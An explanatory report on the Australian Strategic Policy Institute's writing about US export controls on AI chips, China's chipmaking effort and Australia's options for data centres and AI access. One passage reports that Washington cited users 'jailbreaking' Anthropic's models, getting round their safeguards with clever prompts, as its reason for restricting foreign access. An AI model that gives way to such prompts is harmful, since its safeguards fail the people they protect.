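# The Australian Strategic Policy Institute on semiconductor export controls and AI chips

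## ASPI, advanced chips and the American export controls

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) is a think tank in Canberra that works on defence, security and technology policy. Since 2022, its staff and outside contributors to its commentary site, The Strategist, have written about American export controls on advanced semiconductors. These controls forbid selling or transferring listed items abroad, or require a licence to do so. They aim to keep China from buying the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI chips, mostly Nvidia's) and from getting the machines it would need to make its own equivalents.

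Writers for ASPI debate whether the United States and its partners can withhold computing power, usually called compute, from China, and whether China will learn to do without them. They also debate what Australia should do, as a US ally with no advanced chip factory of its own. The American export controls have changed every year since 2022.

### Who funds ASPI

The Australian Government set up ASPI in 2001 as an independent, non-partisan source of advice, and owns it outright. According to ASPI's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025), the Minister for Defence appoints its governing council, which includes a nominee of the Leader of the Opposition. Revenue in the year to June 2025 was A$14.3 million. The Department of Defence provided $4 million in core funding and another $2.5 million for a Washington office, and federal agencies added about $3 million for projects, events and partnerships. Together,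 these federal contributions made up about two-thirds of revenue. Foreign governments provided 10 per cent, down from 14.1 per cent the year before (ASPI 2025). Defence companies provided 2.8 per cent and other private firms 7.8 per cent.

For readers of ASPI's work on chips, some individual entries matter more than the totals. The US State Department, part of the government whose export controls ASPI assesses, paid about $792,000, more than half of all the foreign government money. Cisco, which competes with Huawei in network equipment, paid $100,000 for a project on "high-risk" technology vendors in the Asia-Pacific. Google, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, all big buyers of AI chips, were sponsors. Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC and the chip equipment maker ASML do not appear in the lists. None of this shows that a funder shaped a conclusion, and ASPI says that its editorial judgements are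 independent and its research goes through internal and external peer review. The funding is a reason to check ASPI's claims about China against sources with other interests, but it doesn't show whether any particular claim is right.

The federal government, ASPI's main funder, has also reviewed it. In February 2024 the head of the prime minister's department asked Peter Varghese, a former head of the foreign affairs department, to examine all federal funding of outside work on national security policy. His *Independent Review of Commonwealth funding for strategic policy work* (Varghese 2024) made 14 recommendations. The government agreed to eight in full and three in principle, and "noted" the other three, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

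Several of them concern ASPI's independence. In its response, the Australian Government supported, in principle, a five-year cycle for operating grants with an open tender, and a government observer on the boards of institutes that receive them. It also promised to amend ASPI's constitution so that the defence minister nominates three of up to eight council members, the opposition leader two and the council itself up to three. The government stopped funding the Washington office after June 2025, arguing that influencing foreign governments is the embassy's job. ASPI says the review also recognised its "groundbreaking analysis", including on China and human rights. An institute that may have to compete for its core grant has some reason to care what ministers think of its work, though it isn't obvious that this pushes it towards harsher writing on China.

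### Whose opinion an ASPI publication carries

ASPI published 34 reports and other research papers in 2024–25. Some are commissioned by a government department, a foreign government or a company, which pays for the project and is named in the acknowledgements. The Office of National Intelligence, for instance, paid $164,800 towards the Critical Technology Tracker, a website that compares countries' research performance in 64 technologies. The Defence Department's core grant funds other reports, on themes that ASPI and the department agree on.

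The Strategist's *About* page describes it as ASPI's "commentary and analysis site". It publishes signed articles by staff and outsiders. In 2024–25 it published 995 articles by more than 300 authors. ASPI had 66 employees at the time, so most of those authors must have come from elsewhere. The site's author list includes the Indian politician Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, who clearly does not speak for ASPI. According to a line at the foot of the site, opinions are "the authors', not ASPI's".

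In practice, it is not always clear who is ASPI staff and who is an outsider. David Uren, who covers trade with China, and Jason Van der Schyff, who covers critical technologies and supply chains, are non-resident fellows, who hold an ASPI title but are not resident staff. Governments also lend people to the institute. In 2024–25 a secondee from the Department of Defence wrote eight Strategist articles and a US Army officer wrote four. Sponsors occasionally pay for collections of articles. The British High Commission, for example, paid $36,300 for a "Strategist compendium".

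ASPI went further than its website disclaimer in an opening statement to Senate Estimates, the parliamentary hearings that examine public spending. It said that judgements and opinions belong to the individual analysts who sign them and that the institute "does not have institutional views". Taken literally, that covers commissioned reports as well as articles. The claim is a little too convenient, since ASPI chooses what to publish and whom to employ, and a body of work can lean one way without anyone adopting a policy. But showing a lean would take many pieces by many authors, because one article in The Strategist is only evidence of what its author thought at the time.

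### How companies make an AI chip

Work on a chip starts with design. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips and owns no chip factory. Its engineers use specialised software, most of it from American suppliers, to lay out tens of billions of transistors (its H100, from 2022, has 80 billion). The finished design becomes a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip.

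A contract manufacturer then prints the design on silicon. For the most advanced chips, this is nearly always the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Its machines coat a disc of silicon with a light-sensitive chemical, project the pattern of one mask onto it, wash away the parts the light has changed and etch the exposed material underneath. They then add fresh material and repeat the cycle for dozens of layers. The projection step is called lithography, and shorter wavelengths of light allow finer patterns. Advanced versions of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV machines in commercial use and also leads in advanced DUV machines.

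Manufacturers name each generation of this technology by its process node, such as 7 nm or 5 nm. The number once referred to the size of a feature on the chip. It is now only a label, but a smaller number still means more transistors in the same area and less electricity per calculation.

A factory can use DUV machines to print lines finer than a single exposure allows by splitting a layer over several masks and exposing it several times, a technique called multi-patterning. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips, in 2018, with DUV machines alone. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of misalignment, so fewer chips on each disc work, and these problems worsen at smaller nodes. Denying a country EUV machines therefore makes advanced chips slow and expensive to produce there, but 7 nm chips remain possible, as Huawei's Mate 60 phone showed in 2023.

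Packaging is the last step in making an AI chip. The chip spends much of its time waiting for data, so the packager mounts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the HBM market, and TSMC also does much of the packaging. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) attributed the current shortage to memory, packaging and factory capacity. A company can also use packaging to get around the controls, by joining several chips from an older node to approach the performance of a newer one.

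A chokepoint is a stage of production with so few suppliers that they can deny others access to it. The American controls target several at once: the chips themselves, design software, memory and lithography machines.

### How the controls grew, 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the export controls. It has a few legal instruments, and most of the history of the controls consists of BIS broadening one or another of them. The Entity List names foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. Technical thresholds require a licence to export any chip above a given performance to certain countries, whoever the buyer is. End-use rules depend on what the buyer will do with the item. The foreign direct product rule can extend these controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment.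 Washington can therefore forbid a Taiwanese company to make chips for a Chinese one, as it did with Huawei in 2020.

The controls that ASPI's authors discuss date from October 2022, although BIS had listed Huawei earlier, in the first Trump administration. In October 2022, BIS began to require licences to export advanced AI chips, and the equipment that makes advanced chips, to China. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how Nvidia then released the A800 and H800 for China, with the link between chips slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and how the Chinese company DeepSeek later used the H800 for its language model.

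In October 2023 BIS closed that gap by restricting chips based on their total processing performance and their performance per unit of area, which also covered the A800 and H800. Nvidia responded the next month with the H20, a cut-down H100 better suited to running models than to training them. In December 2024 BIS targeted the supply chain behind Chinese chips. It restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory and packaging tools to all of China, added 140 Chinese entities to the Entity List and widened the foreign direct product rule, which brought South Korean firms operating in China under the rule.

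The Congressional Research Service listed older-generation technology, open-source research and third-party computing among the areas these rules still left open to China in September 2025. The Entity List covers only the companies it names, and it did not include CXMT, a memory maker central to China's attempt to produce its own HBM. Unlisted companies can also buy for listed ones. In September 2025 BIS added several firms to the list, alleging that they had supplied equipment to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

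The AI Diffusion Rule of 15 January 2025, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, was the most ambitious of the series. It replaced controls on a list of countries with a worldwide licensing system. The United States and 18 partners, including Australia, could buy freely. Most other countries faced a cap on total computing power and a scheme for approving particular data centres in advance. Licence applications for China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of refusal. The rule also covered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and Chinese use of rented computing in third countries. Industry and several allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

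### From the H20 to remote access

The second Trump administration has alternately tightened and loosened the controls. In 2025 BIS required licences for the H20, then approved sales. It also told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences for China, but dropped the requirement in July after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case. The US government takes a share of the proceeds from both H20 and H200 sales. According to the Congressional Research Service, some former officials objected that the government was trading national security decisions for revenue and trade concessions.

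Scrapping the Diffusion Rule had left Chinese companies free to rent access abroad to chips they could not import. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this freedom to a 2009 official opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power through the cloud was not an export. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on restricted chips in a Malaysian data centre, as long as it never took possession of them.

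A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, narrows that freedom. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council ("super intelligence" is the administration's official name for AI). Under the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a "significant volume" of compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre also needs a licence if it takes on such customers later. One that already had them when the rule took effect must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027.

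Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's alert, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across linked sites. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which is roughly 15,800 units. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips that leading laboratories use to train a model.

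BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users. The exception may be hard to police, because a company that rents out servers does not always see what its customers run on them.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Australia is not one of the five, but the data-centre provision applies there as it does everywhere. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad, and it formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's lawyers call some of its statements about past data-centre deals "contestable". BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027.

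In early December 2026, American law permits some sales of advanced chips to China under licence and restricts the renting of the same chips elsewhere. Few licensed chips are reaching China. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported on 18 November that Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China and had left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast. The smuggled supply is harder to measure. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with the controls. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that the committee had also authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department enforces the rules, in case he does not appear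 voluntarily on 17 December.

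## Computing power as a chokepoint for China and for allies

The argument for controlling AI chips is short enough to set out in full:

- Building and running advanced AI takes a great deal of compute.
- That much compute takes chips that only a handful of firms can design and make.
- The United States and its allies can decide whom those firms sell to.
- If they refuse to sell to China, Chinese AI will therefore progress more slowly.

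The conclusion also depends on the often unstated assumption that China cannot get enough compute some other way, such as by smuggling chips, renting them abroad or making its own.

The Strategist's *Pax Silica can reshape supply chains for greater economic security*, a December 2025 article on the US-led Pax Silica supply-chain initiative, makes part of this argument. It says that compute depends on chips, chips on refined minerals, and minerals on energy, water, labour, capital and local consent. It calls control of this chain "a determinant of national power" and notes that the initiative's members host many of the most important firms. The article focuses on how the partners can build more supply of their own, and doesn't argue that withholding chips would slow China.

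The Strategist's *DeepSeek's disruption* (2025) treats export controls as one tool among several for keeping a technological lead. It appeared on 30 January, days after DeepSeek had shaken American technology stocks with R1, a model it had reportedly trained at a fraction of the usual cost. The article argues that DeepSeek's success was no reason to drop the controls and meant only that the United States and its allies had "more work to do", but it offers little evidence that the controls work.

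China also controls some chokepoints in the chain from compute to energy. It processes about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths and produces 98 per cent of its gallium, a metal that chipmakers need, according to *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant 2026), a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney. Beijing banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024. *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China*, from the London institute BISI, argues that this hold over minerals pushed Washington to loosen its chip controls a year later. If so, the allies' control of the chipmakers gives them less leverage than it appears to, because China can retaliate when they use it.

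### Whether compute still decides progress

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (29 April 2026) disputes that chips are a lasting chokepoint. It argues that smuggling undermines enforcement, and that developers are getting more out of the same chips through better algorithms and cheaper ways to run finished models. It also argues that the country that gains most from AI may be the one that spreads smaller models through its economy fastest, even if another country has the largest ones. Its main example is DeepSeek, whose cheap, competitive model it credits to better memory management and synthetic data, with no need for the most advanced chips.

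The usual reply is that Chinese firms themselves complain of shortages. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June, Feith (2026) noted that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips their major constraint. Two of the three experts in *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, a December 2025 collection from the Council on Foreign Relations, made the same point about DeepSeek's chief executive and China's premier, Li Qiang. These people have some motive to exaggerate, since a chip shortage excuses a lag behind American rivals, but they also know better than any outsider what their engineers need.

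Efficiency gains are a weaker objection to export controls than they first appear. A laboratory that halves the compute it needs for a given model can use the savings to train a better one, and American laboratories can copy any method that DeepSeek publishes. Merchant reports that efficiency gains have not reduced total demand, and that the compute used to train leading models still doubles about every six months. Chips therefore remain important, although efficiency helps a laboratory that is short of them stay closer to the leaders than its chip count would suggest.

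Chatham House concedes that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources, but disputes that this will last or that it is enough by itself. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner 2026), a September report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, similarly concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure a permanent American lead. Most of the serious disagreement is therefore about how long the delay lasts and what drawbacks come with it.

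### What each country can produce

The most quoted figures for 2026 come from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that has argued against selling advanced chips to China. Feith used them in his testimony. The institute converts every chip into equivalents of Nvidia's B300, a leading model of 2025. It puts American production at about 6.89 million and Huawei's at between 62,000 and 160,000, so American output is roughly 43 to 111 times Huawei's.

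The comparison slightly overstates the American lead because it sets all American designers against only one Chinese company, Huawei. TSMC also makes most of the "American" chips in Taiwan, and many of them go to buyers outside the United States. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* cites a lower estimate, a 21- to 49-fold American advantage in computing capacity if no American chips went to China. Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, was urging senators to pass a package of bills tightening the controls, so he had reason to choose the figures that make the gap look widest. Even so, a large error in the Chinese numbers would not close a 20-fold gap.

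Some of the evidence on quality comes from Huawei, which has no obvious reason to understate its chips' performance. Chris McGuire, one of the experts in the CFR collection, pointed out that Huawei's own roadmap shows its 2026 chips performing worse than its best 2025 chip. Feith said in June that the newest of them, the Ascend 950PR, still lagged behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

Chinese models are surprisingly close to the American frontier given the size of the chip gap, only months behind by Merchant's estimate. One explanation is the strength of Chinese research. According to The Strategist's *Could've seen it coming*, another article of January 2025, ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker showed that Chinese institutions published 36.5 per cent of the most highly cited machine-learning research between 2019 and 2023, against 15.4 per cent for American ones. Those figures probably overstate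 China's position, since the leading American companies keep much of their best work unpublished. Feith emphasised what he called distillation attacks, in which a laboratory sends a rival's model huge numbers of queries and trains its own model on the answers. The chip gap may also not yet have had time to affect Chinese models.

A simpler explanation is that China has had many more chips than it made. Feith cited an independent estimate that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. The range is too wide for that share to be reliable, but even the low end is a substantial supply. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send Nvidia servers to China through Malaysia.

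Some of the leakage may have been legal. When the Trump administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it apparently also suspended the requirement for a licence to sell to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Feith told the senators that from then until BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026, these subsidiaries could buy servers full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which President Trump had said China should not have. Renting chips was legal for longer. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

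Nobody has yet observed what a strict denial of compute would do to Chinese AI, which weakens any confident claim that the controls have either failed or worked.

### The H20 and H200 sales

In 2025 the United States began allowing sales to China of some AI chips it had previously blocked. The Strategist articles discussed here do not cover these sales, so the assessments that follow come from other sources.

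In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 in return for permission to export the chips to China. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) argued that these chips were too weak to change much for Chinese AI, and that the greater concern was a government taking a cut of the exports it licensed. The South China Morning Post reported that Beijing then opened a security investigation into the H20 that amounted to an import ban.

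The H200 was a much bigger concession. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, says in *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* that the chip is more than six times as powerful as the H20. The American government's share rose to 25 per cent, collected as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way to China. The rule of 13 January 2026 also capped the volume at half of what American customers buy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) estimated in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* that the cap would allow about 890,000 chips, including AMD's equivalent, and that these would raise China's total processing power by more than 250 per cent over its projected level for 2026. IAPS also argued that nobody could stop the Chinese military from using the chips once they were in the country.

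That forecast assumed that China would buy all the chips it could, but it did not. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but by mid-May Beijing's objections had kept sales at zero, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. At the end of August, Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China.

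Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter it reported in November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, that is 80,000 to 96,000 chips, or about a tenth of the cap. Nvidia then halted the shipments, which it announced while Jensen Huang, who has argued for years against giving up the Chinese market, was briefly not chief executive. He is back in the job, so the halt may not be permanent.

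Feith suggested that China, though short of compute, turned it down because some officials wanted to force Chinese laboratories to use Huawei's chips, while others were holding out for Blackwells or already had better chips by other routes. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told reporters that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Feith's first explanation is consistent with Feldgoise's, and with DeepSeek's April announcement that it was moving to Huawei chips.

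The shortage Chinese companies complain about is real, but Beijing was responsible for part of it in 2026, which complicates their complaints as evidence. Chinese laboratories wanted Nvidia's chips, but their government was willing to let them wait so that Huawei would have customers. This also weakens Huang's argument that sales keep China dependent on American technology, since Beijing seems to have anticipated that dependence and rejected it. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, another expert in the CFR collection, argued that by imposing restrictions and then relaxing them, Washington taught China to prepare for the next round and to expect the Americans to back down.

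### When Washington cut off foreign users

Chatham House wanted the United States and its partners to supplement chip controls with other controls, including on who can use the most advanced models and for what. In June 2026 the US government took a similar step, directing Anthropic, a leading American AI company, to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those from allied countries. Anthropic responded by suspending access for everyone, including Americans.

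The Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options*, dated 16 June, treats this as part of a trend. The administration said it acted because users could "jailbreak" the models, using clever prompts to get around their safeguards. The article questions whether this was the only reason, because Britain's AI Security Institute had found similar weaknesses in every earlier model. But it treats Washington's motive as secondary, arguing that as models become more useful for espionage and war, a government will want to keep them for itself. The National Security Agency was reportedly already using Anthropic's Mythos in offensive cyber operations. Australian agencies had negotiated access to Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems, and the article warns that they cannot count on keeping it.

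The article proposes three responses. First, Australia should host the data centres in which American companies train their models, so that "the Americans need us as much as we need them". That would require a compromise on copyright law, since AI companies fear lawsuits over the data they would train on there. Second, Australia should persuade Washington that it is useful as an intelligence partner and as a place that can relieve some of the strain on America's power grid. The article compares this to Australian firms making parts for the F-35 fighter. Third, Australia should develop AI with Europe, Japan, South Korea and Canada in case the United States turns inward anyway.

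The suspension did not last, and in November Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, to the public. Whether Washington formally withdrew the June directive is less clear. According to Morrison Foerster, the export rule of 19 November deleted the Diffusion Rule's licensing category for model weights, which removes one legal route to restricting foreign access. But most foreigners use American models over the internet and never receive the weights. Merchant wrote in August that the directive had shown that Washington can restrict access by nationality and is willing to do so. The return of public access does not change that.

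### Data centres as a bargaining counter

The idea of hosting compute for allies was already familiar on The Strategist. Its *Stability, Alliances and Renewables* (June 2025) argued that computing infrastructure mattered more to Australia's strategic future than building its own models. The DeepSeek article five months earlier had given priority to "sovereign AI capabilities", though it did not mean that Australia should develop them alone.

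The Strategist's *Capturing the data centre gold rush is a strategic imperative for Australia* (2026), published on 25 March, makes the fullest case for attracting data centres to Australia. Two days earlier, the Australian Government had issued expectations for new data centres, covering security, jobs, local innovation, electricity and water. The article supports the aims but finds the targets vague, and it notes that the states, which do much of the approving, still have to turn them into criteria. It also warns the government against overestimating its bargaining power. Australia has land, renewable energy and political stability, and it is beyond the reach of the Iranian drones that can hit data centres in the Middle East. But Southeast Asia has cheaper power, and India is offering foreign firms a 20-year tax holiday. The article also acknowledges that data centres create few permanent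 jobs and that Australia is well within range of Chinese missiles.

One of its questions was whether Australian data centres should serve TikTok, whose Chinese ownership worries Western governments. The US government has since made part of that decision for Australia with its November rule on remote access, although the rule's exception for recommender systems might well cover much of what TikTok does.

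American control of the servers weakens the argument that hosting them gives Australia leverage. American companies would own most of the servers, and American law would still apply to the chips inside. Merchant makes this point about existing projects. In the A$7 billion partnership between the Australian company NEXTDC and OpenAI, for example, the building is Australian, but the models run on Microsoft's cloud. Canberra would still have some power over such a site through planning, electricity and its own security laws. But in a dispute, Washington could stop new chips and software updates, whereas Australia's main threat would be to close a facility its own economy had come to rely on.

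### The case for managed dependence

Merchant's report starts from the same June directive but accepts more of Australia's dependence on American technology. She argues that Australia cannot build leading models itself, because one estimate puts the cost at around US$500 billion, while the most detailed Australian proposal would spend A$4.5–5 billion over five years. Domestically owned data centres would only replace reliance on American cloud companies with reliance on American chip designers. The realistic aim is therefore to negotiate better terms, including access to the same models that Americans can use and reliable computing inside Australia for sensitive work.

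She would seek those terms in three ways. A technology agreement with the US government would exempt Australia from any export controls on models, much as the AUKUS defence pact already allows licence-free trade in many military goods. The leading AI companies would agree to give Australia timely access to new releases. Canberra would approve American data centres in exchange for commitments on capacity and price.

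She largely agrees with the June article on data centres but is more precise about which kind would help. Ordinary centres that answer users' queries give Australia little bargaining power, because American cloud companies have other places to put them. These companies have announced about US$16.5 billion of investment in Australia, compared with $18.1 billion in Japan and $36.2 billion in India. Training new models abroad requires far more trust in the host country, and she sees Canada as Australia's only close competitor for that work. She would also add processed minerals and security testing of AI models to Australia's assets.

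She differs from the June article most on diversification. France and Canada have both backed national AI companies, Mistral and Cohere, and in her account both are falling further behind. A coalition of middle powers would presumably do better than either alone, but it would still offer Australia a second-best model when Washington withheld the best one. Diversification is also in tension with the rest of the June article's advice. Merchant thinks Australia's bargaining power comes from being indispensable and trusted, and that the United States has to give less weight to what a partner offers if that partner is actively looking for alternatives. By that reasoning, building a fallback with Europe and Japan could weaken the pitch to Washington, though a partner with no fallback has to accept whatever terms it gets.

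Britain's experience suggests that signed commitments may offer little protection. Its agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are all stronger than Australia's with Anthropic, yet the June directive still applied to all foreign nationals. Britain also has a technology agreement with the US government, but Washington was able to suspend it because it had tied the agreement to unrelated trade issues. Merchant argues that Australia should insist on a stand-alone agreement. She concedes that any such agreement will last only as long as the American interest behind it, so she emphasises training centres that an American company could not easily abandon. So far, American companies mainly use Australia to run finished models for the region, and she judges that none of the country's assets yet gives it the leverage it needs.

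## China's effort to build its own chip industry

By making Chinese laboratories wait for Huawei's chips, Beijing is betting that Chinese factories can eventually supply them. Commentary on that bet often slides between four meanings of "self-sufficiency":

- making one advanced chip at all
- making it in volume
- making it at a cost that could compete with foreign suppliers
- making the machines that make it

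China can make advanced chips, and it can make them in volume for phones, but it looks doubtful that it can do so at a competitive cost. Chinese toolmakers cannot yet make replacements for Dutch lithography machines.

Huawei's Mate 60 phone, released in August 2023, started much of this argument. SMIC made its processor, the Kirin 9000S, on a 7 nm process. The Strategist's *Huawei’s new Mate 60 phones are a lesson in unintended consequences* (30 November 2023) treated the chip as proof that one part of the American controls had failed, because the October 2022 rules were supposed to hold China at 14 nm.

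### How SMIC printed a 7 nm chip

SMIC had no EUV machines, so it relied on a form of multi-patterning with its DUV machines. One DUV exposure can print lines roughly 80 nm apart. To place them closer together, the factory prints temporary ridges, coats them with a thin film and etches away everything except the film on the ridges' sides. This leaves two thin walls per ridge, which serve as the template for lines at half the original spacing. Repeating the process on those walls halves the spacing again.

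In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) report signs of both versions in a later SMIC chip, the Kirin 9030, which their firm, SemiAnalysis, cut open. The silicon fins that carry current through its transistors appear to have started as a pattern with 128 nm spacing, which was halved twice to about 32 nm. The finest wires, 32.5 nm apart, also seem to have needed two halvings. Wires 38 to 40 nm apart needed only one, but that is about the smallest spacing one halving can produce, so more layers will need the longer process as the spacing shrinks further.

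TSMC had used DUV lithography to make 7 nm chips in 2018, so the method was known. SMIC was shipping a 7 nm chip by mid-2022, a few months before the October export controls. Those controls could have stopped SMIC from improving the process or expanding production, but they came too late to keep it at 14 nm.

### The loophole and the case for tighter controls

The author calls Washington's decision to leave DUV machines uncontrolled a "massive loophole". The term fairly describes the effect, since SMIC could legally buy the equipment for chips that the controls were meant to prevent, but it suggests careless drafting, and part of the problem was that the best machines came from an ally. *The Lithography Loophole*, an April 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the delay in Dutch restrictions. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly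 agreed on restrictions in January 2023, but the Dutch did not extend theirs to advanced DUV and inspection tools until September 2024, and Chinese companies stockpiled in the meantime.

The article also says that the sanctions "fuelled innovation" in China, but concludes that Washington should tighten them. It warns that relaxing them would speed up Chinese innovation too, which seems to imply that any American policy would have that effect.

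The claims are consistent if one separates China's motive for building its own chip industry from its means of doing so. The controls gave Chinese companies a reason to invest in domestic suppliers, and that reason would survive repeal because the companies would expect the controls to return. But repeal would also give them better machines, while tightening would take machines away and add little to an already strong motive.

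This argument works only if China's motive to build its own chip industry can hardly get stronger, which is doubtful for lithography. A Chinese factory that can still buy from ASML has good reason to avoid an unproven local machine. A complete ban would remove that option and give Chinese toolmakers guaranteed customers. The author hopes that tighter rules will force China into "the arduous process" of rebuilding its lithography supply chain, but if China completed that process, lithography controls would no longer hold it back. The article doesn't say how many years of delay would justify that risk.

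The Mate 60 is also weak evidence for the innovation claim. The author attributes its chip to Western machines and existing designs, which suggests gaps in the export controls more than a surge in innovation.

### What the cost example leaves out

The article argues that 5 nm chips were within China's reach. It estimates that using DUV machines would raise lithography costs by around 60 per cent, and that lithography makes up about a third of the cost of a 5 nm chip. The total cost would therefore rise by about 20 per cent, which a subsidised company could easily absorb.

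The calculation holds the other two-thirds of the cost constant, but repeated patterning also requires more coating, etching and inspection, which raises some of those costs.

Yield, the share of chips that work, matters more. The cost of a working chip is the cost of processing a wafer (the disc of silicon) divided by the number of working chips on it. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 per cent. If a rival's yield were 80 per cent and SMIC's wafers cost 20 per cent more, each working SMIC chip would cost 1.2 × 80/20 = 4.8 times as much. The 40 to 50 per cent premium probably refers to wafers, because if it referred to working chips, TSMC would have to be scrapping at least 70 per cent of its own output.

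The other omission is throughput. The institute estimates that Chinese factories need one and a half to two times as many hours per wafer on immersion DUV machines, the most capable kind of DUV, as TSMC, which also uses EUV. More machines would make up for this at extra expense, but a company that cannot buy them has to produce fewer wafers, however much money it has.

### Phones in volume, AI chips less certainly

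*Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip*, a 2023 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), doubted that SMIC could make such chips profitably on a large scale. It suggested that the new phone might remain a small part of Huawei's range. Huawei has since shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips, according to the company's own figure, reported in October 2026 in Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. That largely settles the question of volume for phones, but leaves open whether SMIC makes the chips at a profit.

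SMIC had record quarterly revenue of $3.19 billion and a 123.4 per cent rise in profit, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. But SMIC's co-chief executive credited unexpectedly strong demand for power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. These are mostly made with older processes, so the results aren't clear evidence of progress in advanced chips.

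AI processors are harder to make than phone chips because they are much bigger, and a single defect can ruin a whole chip. In the simplest model of random defects, the share of chips that work falls exponentially with chip area. If 20 per cent of 600 mm² AI processors worked, about 69 per cent of 140 mm² phone chips, the size of the Kirin 9030, would work at the same defect rate. Huawei can therefore sell a lot of phones and still struggle to supply data centres.

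Much of Huawei's AI hardware has also depended on foreign parts. According to the American Enterprise Institute, most of the 800,000 AI processors that Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025 used silicon made by TSMC. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) reported that a shell company illegally obtained more than two million TSMC chips for Huawei before the scheme ended in 2024. It also reported that most of the high-bandwidth memory in Huawei's processors came from abroad. As Huawei's stockpile of TSMC chips runs out, its output in 2026 is a better test of what SMIC can make.

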